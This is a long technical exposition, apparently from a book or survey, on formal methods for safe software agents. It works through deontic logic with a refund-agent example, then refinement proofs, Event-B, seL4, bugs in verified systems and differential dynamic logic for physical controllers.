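These four statements describe an ordinary situation, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Lines 1 and 2 give OB ¬r by distribution, and lines 3 and 4 give OB r. The no-conflicts principle rules out having both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has an example with the same structure, in which someone must keep a promise or else apologise.

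Rewriting line 2 or line 3 doesn't help, because the new version adds nothing to the other lines. If line 3 becomes OB(u → r), it follows from line 1 by inheritance, because ¬u implies u → r. OB(u → delete) follows in the same way, so the rewritten rule gives no guidance about what to do after a mistake. If line 2 becomes ¬u → OB ¬r, it follows from line 4.

The most common repairs treat conditional obligation as something other than an ordinary "if … then". In one, which Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, OB(r | u) means that r holds in the best of the worlds where u holds. The shop can rank worlds as follows, from best to worst:

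1. The agent makes no unconfirmed refund and reports none.
2. It makes one and reports it.
3. It makes one and hides it.

Under this ranking, OB ¬u, OB(¬r | ¬u) and OB(r | u) are all true, and u can be true as well without contradiction, because u and OB(r | u) don't imply OB r. But an agent that has just made the mistake needs to know that it must now report it. Many logicians therefore allow the step to OB r once u is settled, meaning nobody can change it. After the payment has gone out, only worlds that include it are compared, so the duty not to report no longer applies.

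The condition that u is settled matters. Suppose another rule requires any unconfirmed refund to be small. If the mere fact that the agent is going to make an unconfirmed refund triggered this rule, the agent would have a duty to make a small unconfirmed refund. By inheritance, it would then have a duty to make an unconfirmed refund, which the shop forbids. James Forrester's original 1984 version of this puzzle concerns a murderer who ought to kill gently.

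### Forbidden actions as steps into a violation state

Standard deontic logic applies "obligatory" to statements, but most rules for agents concern actions. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a system he published in 1988 that expresses such rules in dynamic logic. It adds one atom, V, which is true in states where a violation has occurred. An action α is forbidden if every way of doing it leads to such a state:

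```
IM α  =  [α]V
PE α  =  ⟨α⟩¬V
OB α  =  [not α]V
```

The order of actions now matters, so the system can distinguish a report before a refund from a report after it. For example, IM(α ; β) is equivalent to [α] IM β, so a sequence is forbidden exactly when doing its first part makes the second part forbidden. With "refund" for an unconfirmed refund, Chisholm's rules become:

```
[refund] V₁                     the agent must not refund
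[refund][not report] V₂         after a refund, it must report
[not refund][report] V₃         without a refund, it must not report
```

These formulas don't conflict, because they describe what would happen after different actions. They don't include the fact that the agent did make the refund, and Meyer concedes that his system can't express that fact.

The rules need separate violation atoms. If they shared one atom, V, and reporting didn't make it false, V would stay true after an unconfirmed refund whether or not the agent reported the refund. Reporting and not reporting would then both be forbidden. Meyer and his colleagues also compared V before and after an action. An action that makes V true is then a deterioration, and one that makes it false is an improvement.

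Ross's paradox remains, since OB α implies OB(α ∪ β). Meyer's definition also permits an action if at least one way of doing it avoids a violation. The faulty "approve" that omits P would be permitted, because it causes no violation when the amount is small. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* considers the opposite definition, which forbids an action if at least one way of doing it leads to a violation, and finds that both definitions have implausible consequences.

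The opposite definition permits α only if [α]¬V. The invariant proof for the refund agent has this form, since it covers every amount the language model might choose. The definition also solves the free-choice problem, because [α ∪ β]¬V is equivalent to [α]¬V ∧ [β]¬V. But if it permits firing a gun, it also permits firing it while aiming at the president, because that is one way of firing it. Meyer's remedy is to state which accompanying actions the permission covers. Oddly, an action with no runs, such as "approve" once R has reached L, is both forbidden by Meyer's definition and permitted by this one.

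Looking only at the final state also permits the sequence "refund, then log" if an agent can remove V after an unconfirmed refund by writing a log entry. Ron van der Meyden objected in 1996 that this lets the end justify the means, and proposed marking individual steps as permitted. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven later marked both states and steps as green or red. They required every green step from a green state to lead to a green state, so any step from a green state to a red one must be red.

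The action "not α" is also hard to define. Meyer interprets it as taking a step that doesn't include α, and evaluates a formula only after the part of the trace that the action restricts. "Report or don't report" restricts nothing, so [report ∪ not report]φ means that φ is true now, while [report]φ and [not report]φ describe the state one step later. As a result, the choice axiom, which splits [α ∪ β]φ into [α]φ and [β]φ, fails in some cases. The invariant proof for the refund agent relies on this axiom. Later work often allows "not" only before single actions, where it causes fewer problems.

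### Actions the author never thought of

Suppose one of the refund agent's tools can change a customer's email address, and no rule mentions this. Standard deontic logic has no separate category for such an action, since every action in every world is obligatory, forbidden or optional. But a finite list of rules may imply neither that the action is forbidden nor that it is permitted.

Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, define weak permission as the failure to derive a prohibition. Their example is the criminal-law principle that whatever isn't prohibited is permitted. A strong permission requires a rule that grants it. (As *Obligation Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* notes, "strong permission" can also mean that every way of performing the action is acceptable.) Accepting weak permission gives a default-allow system, and requiring an explicit grant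 gives a default-deny system.

| What the rules imply about an action | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| It is permitted | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| It is forbidden | blocked | blocked |
| Neither | goes ahead | blocked |

The agent can change the email address under default-allow but not under default-deny. If the author forgets a rule, a default-allow system may allow a harmful action, while a default-deny system may block a useful one. For an agent with access to money and private data, blocking a useful action is usually less harmful, and users are more likely to report it.

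Default-deny requires only a proof that an action is permitted, while default-allow requires showing that no proof of a prohibition exists. For rules in full first-order logic, no algorithm can always do this.

Default-deny works only if the rules distinguish the harmful action from the permitted ones. For the email agent that could leak a password between reading and replying, Barke and Murali suggest "capability permissions" that allow only reading and replying. These permissions would still allow a reply that contains the password. Their other permission rules cover delegation. An agent may give a subagent only capabilities it has itself, and nobody may use a revoked capability.

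Some logicians doubt that "you may pay refunds" can be true or false when a manager says it to grant permission. Input/output logic avoids the question by treating norms as pairs of a condition and a duty. It takes facts as input and gives obligations as output. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2024) extends an earlier treatment of weak and strong permission to the whole family of input/output logics.

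Permission also differs from power. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) distinguishes what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what its actions count as. In the paper's example, agents share a resource and ask a chair for access. An agent with a request already pending may send another without being punished, but it has no power to make a valid one, so the chair ignores it. A specification for a refund agent would similarly define whose approval counts. The agents in Artikis's example can also vote to change the rules while the system is running.

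### Who may grant a permission

In authorization logics, the formula "A says φ" means that A asserts or supports φ, where A can be a person, a department or a program. This formula does not imply φ. For example, if a customer writes that the administrator has approved a refund, the corresponding formula is "customer says (admin says approved)", which does not imply "admin says approved".

Garg (2009), in *Proof Theory for Authorization Logic*, gives an example in which an administrator lets an employee read government data if the personnel department confirms her team and the government confirms her security clearance. For the refund agent, the administrator's policy on a customer's file might be:

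```
Policy   ∀x ((support says assigned(x)) ∧ (security says cleared(x)) → open(x))
S        support says assigned(agent)
C        security says cleared(agent)
```

The administrator delegates the question of assignment to the support department and the question of clearance to the security department. A statement by support about clearance would have no effect.

To show that the agent may open the file, we have to prove "admin says open(agent)". In a simplified form of the rule for "says", we prove "A says φ" by keeping only assumptions of the form "B says ψ", removing "A says" from A's own statements, and proving φ from what remains.

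```
admin says Policy, S, C ⊢ admin says open(agent)     says
Policy, S, C ⊢ open(agent)                           ∀ left with agent
(S ∧ C) → open(agent), S, C ⊢ open(agent)            → left
    S, C ⊢ S ∧ C                                     ∧ right
        S, C ⊢ S                                     axiom
        S, C ⊢ C                                     axiom
    open(agent), S, C ⊢ open(agent)                  axiom
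```

The rule assumes that the administrator can rely on the fact that support and security made their statements. According to Garg, most, but not all, authorization logics allow the corresponding derivation in his example.

These sequents have only one formula on the right because Garg's logic is intuitionistic, so a proof of "φ or ψ" must establish one of the two. To show why this matters, he describes an office door that employees may open on weekdays and managers on other days. In classical logic, Alice, who is both an employee and a manager, can use "it is a weekday or it isn't" to prove that she may enter, and an auditor reading the proof can't tell which rule let her in. In intuitionistic logic, she has to prove either that it is a weekday or that it isn't.

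In proof-carrying authorization, which Andrew Appel and Edward Felten introduced, administrators publish their rules as digitally signed certificates. The requester collects the relevant certificates, constructs a proof and sends both with the request. The program guarding the file checks the signatures and the proof, and grants access only if both are valid.

Garg leaves the search for a proof to the requester mainly because searching takes more computation than checking. For most logics, the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length, but finding one takes at least exponential time in general and is often undecidable. The requester may also know which certificates matter or be able to ask a person for help. As with other proof certificates, a language model could do the searching.

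Even checking a proof takes several milliseconds, which is too slow for a file system that handles thousands of operations a second. In Garg's file system, a trusted program checks each proof once and issues a short signed token, which the file system can check in microseconds. If the proof depends on the time or the state of the system, the token includes those conditions. Revocation needs a separate mechanism, because a logic takes its assumptions as given.

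### Conflicting rules

Suppose the shop requires a refund for every faulty item and forbids refunds that the customer hasn't confirmed. If an item is faulty and the customer hasn't confirmed, the agent has a duty to refund and a duty not to. Removing the no-conflicts principle from standard deontic logic isn't enough to handle this:

```
OB refund, OB ¬refund          given
OB(refund ∧ ¬refund)           combining the two duties
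OB leak                        inheritance
```

The last step works because a contradiction implies everything, so two conflicting duties make every action obligatory. A logic can block this by not allowing duties to be combined, by restricting inheritance, or by dropping the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Each repair also blocks harmless inferences. For example, an agent with the duties "write a log entry" and "if you write a log entry, record the time" might no longer be able to infer that it must record the time, even though neither duty is part of the conflict. Adaptive logics drop the problematic principles only for the duties that conflict.

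A simpler solution is to rank the rules. Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, hold unless a stronger rule defeats them:

```
r₁   faulty ⇒ OB refund
r₂   unconfirmed ⇒ OB ¬refund
r₂ is stronger than r₁
```

While the request is unconfirmed, r₂ overrides r₁ and the agent must not pay. Once the customer confirms, r₂ no longer applies and r₁ requires the refund. New information can overturn a conclusion in such a system, whereas in the sequent calculus, adding an assumption to a provable sequent never makes it unprovable.

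If neither r₁ nor r₂ is stronger, the outcome depends on how the system treats weak permission. Governatori and Rotolo give an example that fits the refund agent if we add two rules. The first requires the agent to consult a human whenever both refunding and not refunding are permitted. The second, which is weaker, forbids disturbing humans. Because r₁ and r₂ cancel out, the agent can establish neither a duty to refund nor a duty not to, so both options are weakly permitted and the agent should consult a human. According to Governatori and Rotolo, a standard method of weighing arguments, grounded semantics, instead upholds the rule against disturbing humans. They propose a new semantics that supports weak permission in such cases.

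Programmers built deontic operators into agent languages long before language models. Mascardi and colleagues give the example of IMPACT, from the late 1990s. Rules in an IMPACT program determine which actions are permitted, forbidden, obligatory, waived or to be done. The agent needs a set of these conclusions in which no action is both permitted and forbidden, and the agent does everything obligatory and only what is permitted. If the rules make issuing a particular refund both obligatory and forbidden, no such set exists.

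### When every action is forbidden

Standard deontic logic excludes this situation because it assumes there is always an acceptable world, but Meyer's system allows it. The earlier conflict between paying every confirmed request in full and never paying out more than L becomes an example if payment is due on the same day. If R = L and a confirmed request is still waiting at closing time, paying it exceeds the limit, and doing anything else, including halting the agent, misses the deadline.

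The agent then needs a ranking of violations. If the limit and the deadline have separate atoms, the shop can rank missing the deadline as less serious than breaking the limit, so the agent should leave the request unpaid. This selects the best of the remaining options, as Hansson's conditional obligation does. A further rule can require the agent to act after missing the deadline, for example by telling the customer and passing the request to a human. If two options are equally bad, the specification needs a fixed fallback, or the choice will be left to the language model.

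A designer can look for such dilemmas before deployment. If the agent can approve, pay or refuse, and V stands for any violation, the formula to prove is

[(approve ∪ pay ∪ refuse)∗] (⟨approve⟩¬V ∨ ⟨pay⟩¬V ∨ ⟨refuse⟩¬V).

The test requires that in every state the agent can reach, at least one action avoids a violation. The shop's rules fail this test at closing time when R = L and a confirmed request is waiting. If the shop changes the deadline rule so that a refusal also counts as an answer, the agent can refuse the request without breaking either rule.

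## Linking a specification to the code that runs

The proof that the refund agent never overspends covers a three-line program in which nothing interrupts an action. A real shop would run a much larger program, with a web server, a database and several customers asking for refunds at once. The proof applies to that program only if it does nothing that the three-line program couldn't do.

### Refinement

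A concrete system refines an abstract one if every trace of the concrete system, described in the abstract system's variables, is also a trace of the abstract system. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) defines implementation the same way, as inclusion of one set of behaviours in another. Every trace property of the abstract system therefore holds for the concrete one, so R ≤ L does not have to be proved again for the concrete system.

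The definition works only if specifications allow stuttering steps. Lamport and Merz's example is a clock that shows only the hour. A clock that also shows minutes should count as an implementation, but it takes 59 steps between changes of the hour, so the hour clock's specification has to permit steps in which the hour stays the same.

Nobody can compare infinitely many infinite traces one by one, so proofs compare single steps. A refinement mapping assigns to each concrete state the abstract state that it represents. The mapping proves refinement if it meets two conditions:

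- Every concrete starting state maps to an abstract starting state.
- Every concrete step maps to an abstract step, or leaves the abstract state unchanged.

Suppose the refund code keeps a list of paid amounts and a list of unpaid ones. It also stores a running total T of both lists, to avoid adding them up for every request. The mapping sets R to the sum of the paid list and P to the sum of the unpaid list. With L = 500, a run might look like this:

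| Concrete step | Paid | Unpaid | T | R | P | Abstract step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| approve 200 | – | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 | approve 200 |
| approve 250 | – | 200, 250 | 450 | 0 | 450 | approve 250 |
| sort the list | – | 250, 200 | 450 | 0 | 450 | none |
| pay | 250, 200 | – | 450 | 450 | 0 | pay |

The approval step needs an extra argument, because the code tests T + a ≤ L and the specification tests R + P + a ≤ L. In a state with T = 0 and 400 in the unpaid list, the code would approve another 300 and the specification would not. The code never reaches such a state, and Lamport and Merz point out that the condition on steps only has to hold for reachable states. The proof therefore starts with an invariant of the code, that T equals the sum of both lists.

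A mapping can reinterpret internal variables, but not external ones, which are visible outside the system. Suppose the external variable R is the money that has left the shop's bank account, and the code pays 200 and 250 in two separate transfers. R goes from 0 to 200 to 450, but the specification only allows one step from 0 to 450. The code therefore doesn't refine the specification, even though R never exceeds L. The designer has to change the code or allow partial payments in the specification.

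*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) shows that some correct implementations have no refinement mapping. In one example, the specification chooses ten values in advance and then displays them one at a time, while the implementation chooses each value as it displays it. Both can display the same sequences of values, but after the first value appears, the specification's state contains nine more that the implementation hasn't chosen, so no function of the implementation's state can supply them.

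The remedy is to add a prophecy variable to the implementation, which predicts later choices without influencing them. A history variable records past events that the code no longer needs. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under three technical conditions, adding both kinds of variable always makes a mapping possible. Lamport and Merz admit that they never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example. Their newer kind predicts which of several actions will come next, and they find it much easier to use.

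### Event-B's proof obligations

Event-B breaks a refinement proof into sequents called proof obligations, which a tool generates from the models. The textbook chapter *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* develops a controller for a one-way bridge between the mainland and an island. At most d cars may be on the bridge and island together.

The first model ignores the bridge and counts the cars, n, that are away from the mainland:

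```
leave mainland    when n < d    then n := n + 1
reach mainland    when 0 < n    then n := n − 1
```

The condition after "when" is the event's guard. The chapter first defines the events without guards, and the proof that they preserve n ≤ d fails at n ≤ d ⊢ n + 1 ≤ d. Adding the guard n < d fixes this. Another proof obligation is that some event is always possible, which here means n < d ∨ 0 < n. This fails for d = 0, when no car can ever enter, so the chapter adds the axiom d > 0.

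The first refinement replaces *n* with three numbers: *a* cars on the bridge heading for the island, *b* cars on the island, and *c* cars on the bridge heading back.

```
leave mainland    when a + b < d ∧ c = 0    then a := a + 1
reach island      when 0 < a                then a := a − 1, b := b + 1
leave island      when 0 < b ∧ a = 0        then b := b − 1, c := c + 1
reach mainland    when 0 < c                then c := c − 1
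```

The invariant a + b + c = n links the two models and plays the part of the refinement mapping. A second invariant, a = 0 ∨ c = 0, makes the bridge one-way. The main obligations are as follows:

| Obligation | What to prove | Example from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| GRD | Whenever the concrete event is possible, so is the abstract one | a + b + c = n, a + b < d, c = 0 ⊢ n < d |
| INV, existing event | The event preserves every invariant, including the link between the models | a + b + c = n ⊢ (a + 1) + b + c = n + 1 |
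| INV, new event | The same, with the abstract state unchanged | a + b + c = n ⊢ (a − 1) + (b + 1) + c = n |
| SIM | Both versions of an event give the same values to variables that the models share | Needed once the traffic lights arrive, because a, b and c then appear in both models |
| NAT and VAR | Every new event lowers some natural number | "Reach island" and "leave island" both lower 2a + b by 1 |
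| DLF | Whenever the abstract model can act, so can the concrete one | Some car can always move |

GRD, INV and SIM establish trace inclusion. A controller that never lets a car move would satisfy all three, because it produces no trace that the specification forbids. DLF rules out that controller, and VAR prevents new events from running forever while the existing ones wait.

Drivers can't count the cars on an island, so the second refinement adds traffic lights. "Leave mainland" now has the guard "the mainland light is green", and an invariant requires that whenever this light is green, a + b < d and c = 0. The island has a similar light. Five proofs then fail, and they expose three mistakes:

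- Two INV proofs get stuck in a state where both lights are green. The chapter adds the invariant that at least one light is red, and makes each light turn the other red when it turns green.
- Two more INV proofs, one for each light, fail because the light stays green after the last permitted car has passed. That car's event now has to turn the light red.
- The VAR proof fails for every choice of number, because the lights could alternate forever, too fast for any driver to pass. The chapter lets a light change only after a car has used the other one.

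Even the finished controller is correct only if drivers stop at red lights. The chapter models the drivers and the equipment to make such assumptions explicit.

### Two refund requests at once

The refund specification tests the limit and adds the approved amount in a single step. Code on a busy server often does these as two operations, with other requests running in between. For request i with amount aᵢ:

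```
test i    when aᵢ > 0 ∧ R + P + aᵢ ≤ L    then passedᵢ := true
add i     when passedᵢ                    then P := P + aᵢ, passedᵢ := false
```

Suppose L = 500 and two customers each ask for 300:

| Step | P afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | 0 |
| request 1 passes the test, since 0 + 0 + 300 ≤ 500 | 0 |
| request 2 passes the test, since 0 + 0 + 300 ≤ 500 | 0 |
| request 1 adds 300 | 300 |
| request 2 adds 300 | 600 |

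The next payment takes R to 600. Ordinary tests can easily miss this, because it happens only when the second check runs between the first check and the first addition.

In Event-B, "test" is a harmless new event, since it changes neither R nor P. "Add" should refine "approve", and SIM holds because both add the amount to P. GRD fails. For request 2, it requires a proof of

```
R + P ≤ L, P ≥ 0, passed₂ ⊢ R + P + a₂ ≤ L
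```

With L = 500, R = 0, P = 300 and a₂ = 300, everything on the left is true and the right side is false. The program reaches this state in the fourth row of the table, so the program is wrong.

A developer might try to rescue the proof with a new invariant, that R + P + aᵢ ≤ L whenever request i has passed its test. GRD then holds, but INV fails, because request 1's addition has to preserve the invariant for request 2:

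```
R + P + a₁ ≤ L, R + P + a₂ ≤ L ⊢ R + (P + a₁) + a₂ ≤ L
```

Two requests of 300 at P = 0 also refute this. Both pass the test, but once the first has gone through, the second proceeds on a result that is out of date.

One repair is a lock, which a request takes before its test and releases after its addition. No other request can then add between the two, so the test's result still holds when the addition happens. "Pay" can run in between without harm, because it leaves R + P unchanged. But "pay" has to be a single step as well. If an addition falls between R := R + P and P := 0, the second assignment erases an approval that hasn't been paid. If a process crashes while holding the lock, no other request can proceed.

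The other repair is a single database operation that adds a to P only if R + P + a ≤ L still holds at that moment. The concrete guard is then the same as the abstract one, and GRD is trivial. The proof now relies on the database to carry out the operation as one step, so the database becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything that a verification result assumes to be correct without proof.

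### How refinement can destroy secrecy

Refinement preserves every property of single traces, but it can break secrecy, which is a hyperproperty. In the earlier example, Ana sees a yes-or-no answer v and must not learn Ben's secret fraud flag h. The code v := h refines the specification v := ∗, which allows either answer, but it reveals h to Ana. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) discusses this problem as the "refinement paradox".

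A programmer reads ∗ as freedom to pick any convenient value, but someone relying on secrecy reads it as a value that carries no information about h. Ordinary refinement preserves only the first meaning.

Morgan's solution adds a variable H, the "shadow" of h, for the set of values of h that an observer must still consider possible. If Ana knows nothing about the flag at first, v := ∗ leaves H = {0, 1}, while v := h shrinks H to the flag's actual value. In Morgan's version of refinement, an implementation may not leave the observer with fewer possibilities than the specification does, so v := h no longer refines v := ∗.

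This stricter refinement requires a stronger idea of what observers can see. Consider a program that copies the secret into v and immediately overwrites it, followed by a free choice:

```
v := h ; v := 0 ; v := ∗
v := h ; v := ∗             the next step overwrites the 0 anyway
v := h                      the free choice may keep the value v already has
```

Each line follows from the previous one by an ordinary rule about visible variables. The last line reveals h, so if refinement never increases a leak, the first line must reveal it too. Morgan concludes that we must assume the observer sees every intermediate value of v and, by a similar argument, every branch the program takes. If the refund code writes Ben's flag to a log that Ana can read, deleting the entry later doesn't undo the leak.

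A designer can also avoid the paradox by specifying the visible output as a fixed function of Ana's own messages and account, so the implementation cannot vary it in any other way. This is hard to require of a language model that words its answers differently each time.

### Routes from a specification to code

A refinement proof between two models does not show that the program implements the last model. Developers link the program to that model in several ways, which differ in what they leave unproved.

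| Route | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated source code | The source code meets its annotations | The verifier, the compiler, the libraries and other programs' access to shared data |
| Code generated from a model | The model meets its specification | The generator, the compiler, memory limits and any handwritten code around the result |
| Translation validation | One particular binary behaves like its source | Whether the source meets the specification, and the hardware |
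| Trace validation | The recorded runs fit the specification | All other runs, and the accuracy of the recording |
| Differential testing | Code and model agree on the inputs tried | All other inputs |

Annotated source keeps the specification next to the code. Java programmers write annotations in the Java Modeling Language, JML, and prove them with KeY. Dafny has annotations built into the language, and Verus adds them to Rust. In simplified Dafny, the refund agent's approval might look like this:

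```
method Approve(a: int)
  requires a > 0 && R + P + a <= L
  ensures  P == old(P) + a && R == old(R)
```

The verifier checks that the method's body satisfies the "ensures" line whenever the "requires" line holds, and that every caller satisfies the "requires" line before calling the method. Attempting such a proof can reveal mistakes in heavily used code. In 2015, researchers trying to verify the sorting method in Java's standard library with KeY discovered that its invariant could fail and that the method could crash on certain large arrays.

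KeY's proofs cover single-threaded Java programs, so they don't rule out the refund race. Rust's rules stop two threads from changing the same variable without coordination, which helps if R and P are in the program's memory. If they are in a database, another server can change them between the test and the addition, and the verifier can account for this only if the specification includes it.

With code generation, the proof is about a model, and a tool produces the program from that model. Carro's course slides, *Event-B*, describe a process in which people write and refine abstract models, have less to do on the concrete ones, and leave the final translation and compilation to tools. The proof assistant Coq can similarly turn verified functions into OCaml code. Both the tool that does this and the OCaml compiler then become part of the trusted base.

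A compiler can also be proved correct once for all programs, as with CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), CompCert's code and proof together have 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Its specification is short because it only requires the compiler's output to refine its input. In 2011, a team testing C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in an unproved part and in its model of the hardware. The team tested CompCert for six years of processor time and found no errors in its middle stages, though it found such errors in all the other compilers.

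Translation validation works with an unmodified compiler. After each compilation, a separate tool proves that the binary does what its source code does. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, used this approach so that they no longer had to trust the C compiler.

Testing code against a specification takes less effort than a proof and works on existing code. In trace validation, the program logs its steps, and a model checker looks for a trace of the TLA+ specification that matches the log. The log can omit some variables, because the checker can search for values that fit. A log of the refund race with two approvals of 300 and no payment in between would fail, because no permitted trace contains both. But the program only produces such a log if the test hits the right timing. Microsoft's engineers combined trace validation with model checking on the software behind one of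 the company's cloud ledgers, and reported finding six bugs in its design and code before they affected customers.

Differential testing runs the code and an executable model on the same inputs and compares the results. Amazon uses it for Cedar, its language for access rules. Cedar grants a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The engineers proved properties like this one about a model of Cedar written in Lean, a proof assistant. The production version is in Rust and has no such proof, so a testing program sends random rules and requests to both versions and flags any difference. In 2024, the engineers reported that writing the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and random testing 21 more. Random testing took less effort, but it relies on the model for the correct answers.

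A verified design offers limited protection without a link to the code that runs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses Raft, a widely used protocol that keeps several servers in agreement and has a TLA+ specification. Antithesis, which sells testing software and so has an interest in the conclusion, argues that the code is only as solid as the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models. It still expects that a protocol like Raft would have far more bugs if built without a formal specification.

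### seL4 and the HACMS exercise

The best-known refinement proof for real software is the one for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor. It keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate.

*3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012), a presentation by NICTA, the Australian research organisation that developed seL4, shows an abstract specification at the top, a more detailed executable specification below it, and the C code at the bottom. The developers generated the executable specification automatically from a prototype written in Haskell. The proof has two main steps, which show that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one.

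| | Original proof | Figures published in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, 7,500 of them verified | about 10,000 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 480,000 lines |
| Effort | about 25 person-years, including design and new research | 2 person-years for the kernel, 11 for the proof, 9 for tools |

The original figures come from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, and the later ones from Fisher and colleagues. By both sets of figures, each line of verified code needed dozens of lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert: a microkernel has no short specification of correctness, and its parts depend closely on one another, whereas a compiler consists of separate passes with separate proofs.

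In 2012, the proof still assumed that the compiler and linker, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware and the management of the processor's caches were correct. The later proof about the binary removed the need to trust the compiler. The developers have had to repair the proof whenever the kernel changed. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report keeping it up to date for almost a decade, which they believed nobody else had done for a proof of this size.

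HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs help against attackers. A "red team" of professional hackers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While one quadcopter was flying, they cut off its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it has no memory errors of the kind hackers usually exploit, that it drops every message without valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. The red team had another six weeks, again with full access to the source code, but couldn't break in.

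For the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions. One held the verified code for critical functions, and the other held Linux with an unverified camera application. They gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was in the air, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing's engineers configured an unmanned helicopter similarly, with the same result.

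The exercise excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. Six weeks without a break-in is also weaker evidence than a proof, since another team might have succeeded. But the second test shows that a system can confine an untrustworthy part without verifying it, as long as verified code controls everything that part can affect. A refund agent can use the same arrangement, with the language model in one partition and the limit check in another.

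### Where verified systems still fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in agreement across several servers, and Chapar stores data across servers under a weaker guarantee. The study found 16 bugs:

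| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows a server to carry out a request twice |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

The lack of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked, because these protocols are notoriously difficult and established systems without proofs have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code either. But the sample was only three systems, all of them prototypes.

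Several of the bugs resemble the refund race, in that the proof treated a series of steps as a single step. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost the data. Verdi also assumed that a server writes each log entry completely or not at all, and a half-written entry made it crash again at every restart.

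Other assumptions failed at the boundary with the network. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but the connecting code used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a client could hide extra commands inside a request, because the code separated commands by line breaks and didn't check for line breaks in the client's text.

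One crash came from code that Coq had generated from a function verified in a model without memory limits. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, so it overflowed the stack when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

The gap in IronFleet's specification had not yet caused a failure, because the code recognised repeated requests even though the specification didn't require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In a refund service, the same gap would let a verified program pay a customer twice if their app resent a request. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't consider recognising repeated requests part of the guarantee they had set out to prove.

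These bugs were in connecting code, specifications and supporting tools that typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of a trusted base that also includes the operating system and the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating tests on these parts. Their toolkit delivers messages twice, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It also disables parts of the code to see whether verification then fails. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

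### Proofs written by language models

Little software has a proof like seL4's, mainly because such proofs take so much work (seL4's took 11 person-years). Language models could reduce that work, and AI agents have already written most of the TLAPS proofs for Cao and colleagues' invariants.

In December 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that the best combination of language model and agent completed more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight real systems verified with Verus. The code and specifications were already written, and most tasks were single steps in a larger proof that people had designed. Completing them is easier than choosing the abstract model, the mapping and the invariants for a new system, which took much of the effort in the older projects.

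Making proofs easier to produce doesn't shrink the trusted base. Dafny and Verus let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, so a developer who accepts proofs from a language model has to reject any that contain such assumptions. The connecting code needs as much testing as before, especially if a language model also wrote it.

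## Neural network controllers in physical systems

The refund agent's variables change only when the agent acts, but a car's position keeps changing between its controller's decisions, so a safety proof has to cover every moment in between. It also has to cover the controller, which may be a neural network whose weights nobody can read as rules. Researchers therefore prove that a class of decisions is safe, and then either show that the network makes only decisions in that class or block any others.

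### Programs with differential equations

Platzer (2007), in *Differential Dynamic Logic for Verifying Parametric Hybrid Systems*, created differential dynamic logic, or dL, by adding one kind of statement to the programs of dynamic logic. In the new statement, {x′ = e & Q}, x changes at the rate e for any length of time, as long as Q stays true. (In this section, a prime marks a rate of change, not the value after a step.) Because the motion may stop at any moment, [x′ = e & Q]φ means that φ holds throughout it. The rules for tests, choices and loops stay the same.

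Suppose a train at position z moves at speed v and must not pass the point m. If it brakes with deceleration b, its motion is {z′ = v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0}. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it is safe if v² ≤ 2b(m − z). For example, at 20 m/s with b = 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres.

One way to prove this is to solve the equations. After t seconds of braking, the train is at z + vt − bt²/2, so the claim becomes an arithmetic statement about every t. But most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula (Platzer, 2025, *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*), and even when one exists, the arithmetic can quickly become undecidable.

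A differential invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that the motion never brings closer to being false, so it can be used without solving the equations. For the train, let e = 2b(m − z) − v², which has to stay at or above 0. While the train brakes, the first term of e changes at the rate −2bv and the second at the rate +2bv. These rates cancel, so e stays constant. If e starts at or above 0, it therefore stays there, and since v² can't be negative, z never exceeds m.

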